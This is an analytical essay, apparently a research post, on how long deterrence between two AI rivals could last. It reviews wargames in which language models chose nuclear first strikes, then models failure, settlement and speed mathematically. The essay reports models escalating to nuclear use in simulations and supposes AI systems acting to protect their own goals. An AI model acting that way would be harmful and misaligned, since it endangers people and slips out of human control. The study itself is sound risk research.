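The games also reward escalation. Under Payne's rules, a nuclear attack on the rival's cities can gain enough territory to win before the rival can respond, so the games largely leave out the second strike that deterrence depends on. In Touchent's test, retaliation is impossible and the prompt describes a leadership that expects to win, so launching is the best move. The test is more relevant to what a system might do if its rival could no longer retaliate, and the results for that case are worrying.

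Nothing real is at stake in these simulations. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly about nuclear use. Models may therefore be more willing to launch in a game than in reality. But a model may also behave better when it recognises a test.

Payne's models played human leaders, one of whom the instructions described as unpredictable, with a high tolerance for risk. An AI system trying to protect itself and its own goals might act very differently. The models could not inspect each other's code or agree on a settlement that both could enforce, so the games could not test the main reasons for thinking AI rivals would bargain better than people.

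None of the three experiments included human players for comparison, and humans might also have done badly in these games. Jensen and colleagues cite a study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts, but that wargame had no nuclear options.

Finally, the models are older and much weaker than the systems that might one day face each other in a standoff. Claude Sonnet 4 was released in May 2025. More capable systems might anticipate consequences better and avoid crises, or they might be better at finding a winning first strike.

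### An experiment that would measure failure

Measuring how long deterrence lasts would require games that start in peacetime and continue until a large war breaks out. Each system would have weapons that could survive a first strike. Systems would gain a few points for each turn of peace and more for winning a dispute, but in a large war both sides would lose far more points than any dispute could earn them. The program would end some games at random, so no system could plan for a last turn. Disputes, false alarms and accidents would occur at known rates, and the systems could talk, make agreements and inspect each other.

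The failure rate would be the number of large wars divided by the total number of turns, including turns from games without a large war. Comparing the rate in early and late turns would show whether large wars became less likely as the rivals got to know each other.

Such an experiment would have to be large. If war broke out once in 10,000 turns, researchers would need about 250,000 turns to observe 25 wars, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 20 percent. That is about 760 times as many turns as in Payne's tournament, though fewer than the answers Jensen and colleagues collected. To save effort, researchers could estimate separately how often peace turns into a crisis and how often a crisis turns into a war. They would have to start the crisis games from situations that had arisen in the peacetime games, not from invented ones.

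The absolute rate would still depend on the rules, so comparing versions of the game would be more useful. One version could let the systems prove that an escalation was an accident, to test whether they would do so and whether that prevented wars. Others could use human players or successive generations of models.

Researchers could also test the effect of speed. The rivals would make 10 decisions per simulated day in one set of games and 1,000 in another. Sensor faults, repairs and the movement of weapons would follow the same calendar in both. If the faster games had 100 times as many wars per simulated year, nearly all of the risk would depend on the number of decisions. If they had about the same number of wars, nearly all of it would depend on calendar time. A result in between would give an estimate of the share of risk that grows with speed. So far, the only basis for estimating that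 share is Lundgren's rough division of the Cold War's risk between mishaps and crises.

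## Calculating how long a standoff lasts

The simplest forecast assumes that the failure rate never changes. For small yearly risks, the chance that deterrence has not failed after a given time is then

survival = exp(−failure rate × years).

If the risk of failure is 0.05 percent a year, the low end of the range from the nuclear record, a standoff has a 61 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years. At 0.3 percent the chance is 5 percent, and at 2 percent it is about two in a billion. Failure is certain in the long run at all three rates. *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* states that nuclear war is also certain in the long run, as long as its yearly likelihood does not decrease.

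If the rate changes, the rates for each period are added together to give the accumulated risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models the loss of human control over AI, gives a simple example. A rate of 1 percent a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, and the chance of at least one failure is 1 − exp(−0.12), or about 11 percent. The accumulated risk can rise above 1, so it is not a probability. Failure becomes certain in the long run only if the accumulated risk grows without limit.

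### When the rate falls fast enough

Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues (1989), in *The Probability of Nuclear War*, showed that if the yearly risk falls by the same proportion every year, the eventual probability of war stays below 1, whatever the starting risk. Suppose a standoff starts with a failure rate of 2 percent a year and the rate falls by 5 percent of its current value each year, to 1.9 percent, then 1.805 percent, and so on. Added up forever, these rates come to

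0.02 / 0.05 = 0.4,

and the chance that deterrence ever fails is 1 − exp(−0.4), or about 33 percent.

In *Survival Strategies*, Eubanks (2008) expresses the same result in "years at risk". If the rate falls by 5 percent a year, all future years together carry as much risk as 1/0.05 = 20 years at the starting rate. With a starting rate of 2 percent a year, the chance that deterrence never fails is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 percent. More than half of the accumulated risk falls in the first 14 years.

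| Starting rate | No reduction | Falls 1% a year | Falls 5% a year | Falls 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | certain | 86% | 33% | 18% |
| 0.3% | certain | 26% | 6% | 3% |
| 0.05% | certain | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

Halving the starting rate helps as much as doubling the yearly reduction. But if the reductions stop, a low starting rate only postpones failure, which is one reason to agree with Avenhaus and colleagues that the reductions are especially important.

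They also found that failure becomes certain again if the yearly reduction in risk itself shrinks at a constant rate. Suppose the 2 percent failure rate falls by 5 percent in the first year, and each later reduction is 5 percent smaller than the one before. The failure rate then levels off at about 0.7 percent a year rather than reaching zero. At that rate, deterrence has an even chance of failing within 95 years.

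Failure can be certain eventually even if the rate falls toward zero. If the rate is 2 percent in the first year, half of that in the second, a third in the third and so on, the accumulated risk is 0.02 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which has no upper limit but grows extremely slowly. The cumulative probability of failure is only 14 percent after 1,000 years, and it takes about 300 million years to pass the 33 percent of the earlier example. Over any period that matters to the rivals, the speed of the early decline is more important than whether failure is eventually certain.

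Eubanks describes adding one backup every year as a practical way to make a risk fall, and the same arithmetic works for safeguards. Suppose one false alarm a year is serious enough to start a war unless some check catches it, each check misses a tenth of such alarms, and the rivals add one independent check every year. The yearly risk then falls from 10 percent to 1 percent to 0.1 percent and so on, and the chance that a false alarm ever starts a war is 11 percent.

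Eubanks warns that independence is a strong assumption. Any constant chance of an event that defeats every backup at once makes eventual failure certain. A 0.1 percent annual chance of such an event, perhaps because all the checks share a fault, creates a 63 percent chance of failure over 1,000 years, in addition to the risk from separate faults.

### Whether failure rates fall in practice

The historical record gives little sign of a steady decline in war. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset counts a war as large if it killed at least 26,625 people in battle, which puts it in the deadliest quarter of wars. A large war began every 6.2 years on average between 1823 and 1939, and every 12.8 years between 1940 and 2003. The slowdown could be luck, since 62 percent of the constant-risk histories mentioned earlier contain a period at least as long and peaceful. If large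 wars continue at the slower pace, it will take about another 100 years to distinguish the change from luck.

Other researchers using different methods do find a change. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, modelled the full range of battle deaths, not just the largest wars, and identified 1950 as the most likely turning point. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, found changes around the 1830s, 1910, 1950 and 1994. The result depends heavily on the measure used. The *Hemoclysm Working Paper* describes a study by Spagat and van Weezel that found a drop in the size of wars from 1950 only when it divided battle deaths by world population. Clauset objects that dividing by a fast-growing population nearly always makes violence appear to decline.

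Even if wars did become rarer or smaller around 1950, that would not make a long standoff safe. A single drop to a new constant rate lengthens the expected wait for a failure, but failure still comes eventually. The calculation by Avenhaus and colleagues depends on the rate continuing to fall indefinitely.

Nuclear power stations are a more hopeful comparison, because their operators have studied accidents and changed their designs and procedures in response. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, for instance, plants introduced control-room simulators and new emergency instructions. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, compiled 174 accidents and measured how often one caused at least $20 million of damage. The rate per reactor fell from the 1970s and dropped significantly after Chernobyl in 1986. It then levelled off at roughly 0.002 to 0.003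 accidents per reactor per year, with a slight further decline that is not statistically significant.

The median cost of an accident fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, but the largest accidents became a bigger share of the total cost. Fukushima alone accounts for about 60 percent of all the damage in the dataset. Wheatley and colleagues mention a common observation that better control of complex systems suppresses small accidents but often makes extreme ones more frequent or larger. If that happened in a standoff, a drop in false alarms and minor clashes would be poor evidence that a large war was becoming less likely.

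Reactor operators could also learn from real disasters, because the industry survived them. Two AI rivals might not survive a failure of deterrence, so they would have to learn from near misses, which each might hide from the other.

Evidence is mixed on whether AI agents' failure rate rises or falls during a task. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord uses curves of the form exp(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the time scale and κ describes how the failure rate changes. If κ is below 1, the rate falls. According to Zhao, one such fit gave a κ of 0.6 to 0.9 for the best AI models and about 0.37 for people. Zhao also cites concurrent work that corrects for differences between tasks and gets values above 1, which would mean the rate rises.

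Even if the rate fell in this way, deterrence would still be certain to fail eventually, because (t/s)ᵏ grows without limit for any exponent above zero. With an exponent of 0.6, the standoff must last 3.2 times as long for the accumulated risk to double, compared with twice as long at a constant rate.

### Not knowing the rate

The calculations so far treat the failure rate as known. But a forecaster who says "1 percent a year" usually means that the rate could be much lower or higher, and this uncertainty makes a large difference over long periods.

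A gamma distribution is a convenient way to describe belief about an unknown rate. It has a mean and a shape, and a smaller shape means more uncertainty. With a shape of 1, very low rates are the most plausible but a few high ones remain possible, and the chance of survival becomes

survival = 1 / (1 + mean rate × years).

| Years | Rate known to be 1% | Uncertain rate with a mean of 1% |
|---|---|---|
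| 10 | 90% | 91% |
| 100 | 37% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 9% |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 1% |

Being unsure of the failure rate hardly changes the forecast for the first decade, but it raises the chance of lasting 1,000 years about 2,000-fold, because the true rate may be very low. At the start, there is a 10 percent chance that the rate is below 0.1 percent a year. Among standoffs that last 1,000 years, 67 percent have a rate that low, because most of the more dangerous ones have already failed.

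An observer watching such a standoff would gradually lower the estimated rate, from 1 percent at the start to 0.09 percent after 1,000 years. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, compares this to watching a radioactive particle whose half-life is unknown. The longer the particle lasts, the longer the observer should expect it to last, even though only the observer's knowledge has changed and the particle is no more stable than before. Rivals who have survived for a long time may therefore have good reason to feel safer even if they have learned nothing about avoiding war.

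*A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* applies the same reasoning to nuclear war. At a known risk of 5 percent a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for 100 years is 0.6 percent. If 5 percent is only a first estimate, revised as years pass without war, the chance is 17 percent, as the gamma formula also gives. With inputs the author considers more realistic, the same change lowers the chance of war within 100 years from 76 to 57 percent.

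The long-run figures depend on the assumed distribution, just as the estimates from quiet years depended on the prior. With the same mean of 1 percent, a shape parameter of 0.5 gives the standoff a 22 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years, while a shape parameter of 5 gives it a 0.4 percent chance. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns of the same problem for self-driving cars.

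The chance that a standoff lasts a very long time depends most on the lowest failure rates that a forecaster considers possible. Ord points out that the benefit of uncertainty fades if the rate is certain to be above some minimum. If every plausible failure rate were at least 0.1 percent a year, the chance of lasting 10,000 years would be at most 0.005 percent.

At the other extreme, some standoffs might be unable to fail. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) considers software that has never failed in use. As the amount of future use grows, its conservative estimate of the chance that the software keeps working falls towards the chance that the software has no faults. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a standoff cannot fail and a 95 percent chance that it fails at 1 percent a year. After 71 years without a failure,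 the chance that it cannot fail has risen to 9.7 percent, which is also its chance of lasting forever.

Much confidence in a zero failure rate for AI rivals seems hard to justify, because they would have to rule out sensor faults, forged signals, deliberate attacks and every error of judgement, for all future versions of themselves.

### Settling before deterrence fails

A standoff does not have to last forever to end well. The rivals could reach a settlement that removes the need for deterrence, or merge into one system. Suppose that one of these happens at a rate s and that deterrence fails at a rate f. If both rates are constant, the chance that failure comes first is

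f / (f + s).

With a failure rate of 1 percent a year and a settlement rate of 5 percent a year, the chance that the standoff ends in failure is 1/6, or about 17 percent. The standoff lasts about 17 years on average. Raising the settlement rate to 20 percent lowers the chance of failure to about 5 percent, even though the failure rate is still 1 percent a year.

The nuclear record provides very little evidence about s. Since 1955, deterrence between Washington and Moscow has neither failed nor become unnecessary. Someone who started with the same prior for both events would still give each a 50 percent chance of coming first. A higher estimate of s for AI rivals has to come from reasons to think they could bargain better than governments, such as an ability to inspect each other's code.

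A settlement also has to last. If half of all settlements collapse and return the rivals to the same standoff, only half of s counts, and the chance of eventual failure in the example rises from 17 to 29 percent. Settlements that took twice as long to reach but never collapsed would carry the same 29 percent risk, so a quick but fragile agreement could be worth less than a slower one that lasts.

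Not every exit would be welcome to both sides. One rival might gain such an advantage that the other gives in without a fight. The formula counts that as a peaceful end, but the losing side might prefer the risks of a longer standoff, and it might attack first if it saw this end coming.

### What speed changes

Now suppose that the rivals have a speed factor of 100 and that failures and settlements both come 100 times as fast. The failure rate rises from 1 to 100 percent a year and the settlement rate from 5 to 500 percent. (A rate can exceed 100 percent because it measures how often something would happen, on average, if it could happen repeatedly.) The chance that failure comes first is still 100/600, or 17 percent. The standoff ends after two months on average, compared with 17 years at human speed.

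The same holds when rivals learn to avoid war. If speed multiplies both the starting rate of 2 percent and the pace at which it falls, the accumulated risk is still 0.4 and the eventual probability is still 33 percent, but half of that risk now comes in the first seven weeks. If everything speeds up together, speed changes only when deterrence fails.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) use this reasoning in *Existential Risk and Growth* to study whether faster technological progress makes a permanent catastrophe more likely. If each new technology carries a fixed risk, like one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, developing the same technologies sooner leaves the total risk unchanged. If the risk depends on how long the world remains at a dangerous stage, moving through that stage faster lowers the total risk, and staying there forever makes catastrophe certain.

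*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) makes the same division for AI development. It calls the risk that builds up with time "state risk" and the risk of each advance "step risk". Its example has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, with half of the accumulated risk in each category. If safety research kept pace, going through the same stages twice as fast would halve the state risk and lower the chance of catastrophe to 65 percent. If safety research fell behind, the faster route could easily be worse.

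For AI rivals, the outcome therefore depends on which processes speed up. The table starts from a failure rate of 1 percent and a settlement rate of 5 percent at human speed.

| What speeds up | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All failures and settlement | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Half of the failure risk, and settlement | 17% | 10% | 9% |
| Settlement only | 17% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Half of the failure risk only | 17% | 52% | 91% |
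| All failures only | 17% | 67% | 95% |

Settlement could easily be the slower process, because it might need new chips, inspections of physical weapons or approval from human governments, while the rivals kept making decisions at full speed. But if the main danger were faulty hardware and the only obstacle to peace were a long negotiation, faster thinking would remove most of the risk.

Learning can fall behind in the same way. If speed multiplies the danger tenfold but the rate still falls by only 5 percent per calendar year, the accumulated risk in the earlier example rises from 0.4 to 4, and the chance of eventual failure rises from 33 to 98 percent. If only learning speeds up, the chance falls to 4 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a more extreme example, in which danger grows with technology while safety improves on a fixed schedule. In their example, speeding up technology alone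 can reduce the chance of long-term survival from above zero to zero.

Upgrades could undo learning as well. If a new version of a system arrives every ten subjective years and behaves differently enough to return the failure rate to 2 percent, the rate averages 1.6 percent over each cycle and never falls permanently. Deterrence is then certain to fail eventually unless the rivals settle.

Finally, danger might grow faster than speed. Ten crises at once may be more dangerous than ten in a row, because overlapping crises can trigger each other. A later version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper, quoted in 2PML's *Strategy* (2026), makes a similar point about risky experiments. If doubling their pace more than doubles the danger per year, faster growth raises the risk from the experiments, even though it reduces the time spent in a dangerous state. The safest speed may then be in the middle.

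Suppose 99 percent of the failure risk at human speed depends on calendar time, the other 1 percent grows with the square of the speed factor k, and settlement speeds up in proportion to k. With the table's starting rates, the chance of failure is 17 percent at human speed, 4 percent at k = 10 and 17 percent again at k = 100.

### An estimate for two AI rivals

A full estimate needs a starting failure rate, the share of that rate that grows with speed, the reliability of each decision and the time until a settlement. The three columns below all use a speed factor of 100. The starting rates come from the nuclear record. The pessimistic and middle shares are based on the rough division of the Cold War's risk between crises and mishaps, and the one-year wait for a settlement is about how long making new chips takes in the AI Futures Project's story. The other inputs are assumptions.

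| | Pessimistic | Middle | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly failure rate at human speed | 2% | 0.3% | 0.05% |
| Share that grows with speed | half | a quarter | a tenth |
| Fatal errors per decision, compared with people | the same | a tenth | a hundredth |
| Average wait for a settlement | 20 years | 5 years | 1 year |
| Yearly failure rate at k = 100 | 101% | 0.98% | 0.05% |
| Median time to failure without a settlement | 8 months | 71 years | 1,400 years |
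| Chance that failure comes before a settlement | 95% | 5% | 0.05% |

In the middle column, for example, a quarter of the 0.3 percent is 0.075 percent. Making 100 times as many decisions with a tenth of the errors raises that part to 0.75 percent. The other 0.225 percent depends on calendar time and stays the same, so the total is 0.975 percent a year. A five-year wait means a settlement rate of 20 percent a year, so the chance that failure comes first is 0.975/20.975, or about 5 percent.

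The estimated risk that deterrence fails ranges from near zero to near certainty, and no single input explains the whole difference. The next table shows the effect of changing each input of the middle estimate, one at a time.

| Input changed | To its pessimistic value | To its optimistic value |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate at human speed | 25% | 0.8% |
| Share that grows with speed | 8% | 3% |
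| Errors per decision | 28% | 1.5% |
| Wait for a settlement | 16% | 1% |

The share of risk that grows with speed has the least effect here, partly because its range is narrow. A tenfold increase in speed has the same effect as ten times as many errors per decision, so the middle estimate at k = 1,000 would also be 28 percent.

These figures assume that settlement takes the same number of calendar years however fast the rivals think. If settlement also came 100 times sooner, the pessimistic estimate would fall from 95 to 17 percent and the middle one from 5 to 0.05 percent. No other single change in assumptions affects the middle estimate as much.

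Someone unsure which column is right should average the chances of failure, not the inputs. Weighting the middle column at 80 percent and the others at 10 percent each gives a 13 percent chance of failure, most of it from the pessimistic column. If the rivals were still in a standoff after two years, the pessimistic column would be much less likely to be right, since under its assumptions deterrence would probably have failed by then. The chance of eventual failure would drop to 6.5 percent.

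The estimate leaves out learning, which would lower the risk, and fragile settlements and disruptive upgrades, which would raise it. It also treats the inputs as unrelated. Systems that make few errors might also be better at reaching a settlement, which would make very good and very bad outcomes more likely than the separate ranges imply.

### Surviving a million crises

If the rivals never settle, it is also possible to work backwards from a target and ask how reliable they would have to be. To have a 90 percent chance of getting through a million crises, the chance of failure in each one, p, must satisfy

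(1 − p)¹ ⁰⁰⁰ ⁰⁰⁰ = 0.9,

which gives a p of about one in ten million. A 99 percent chance would require about one in 100 million. By comparison, Bundy's estimate for the Cuban crisis was about one in 100.

A million crises would take a very long time at most plausible rates. With a speed factor of 1,000, there would be 20 crises a year if crises sped up fully, and a million would take 50,000 years. If the rivals had a crisis every hour, which might be possible if each network intrusion could lead to war, a million would take 114 years.

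Cutting the failure rate from one in 100 to one in ten million means adding five nines to a reliability of 99 percent. Ord calculates that AI agents need about two more years for each additional nine, if their failure rate is constant within a task and progress continues at the pace METR measured, so five nines would take about ten years. But progress on tasks with clear answers may not extend to crises against a rival that is improving too.

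Even if the rivals achieved such reliability, it would be hard to prove. By the 3/n rule, they would need about 30 million independent test crises without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below one in ten million. That is roughly 80 times the number of answers Jensen and colleagues collected.

The rivals would not need this level of reliability from the start if they learned from each crisis. Suppose the first crisis carries a 1 percent risk of failure and each later one carries 10 percent less risk than the one before. The risks then add up to at most 0.01/0.1 = 0.1, however many crises occur, which leaves about a 90 percent chance of surviving them all. About two-thirds of that risk would come in the first ten crises.
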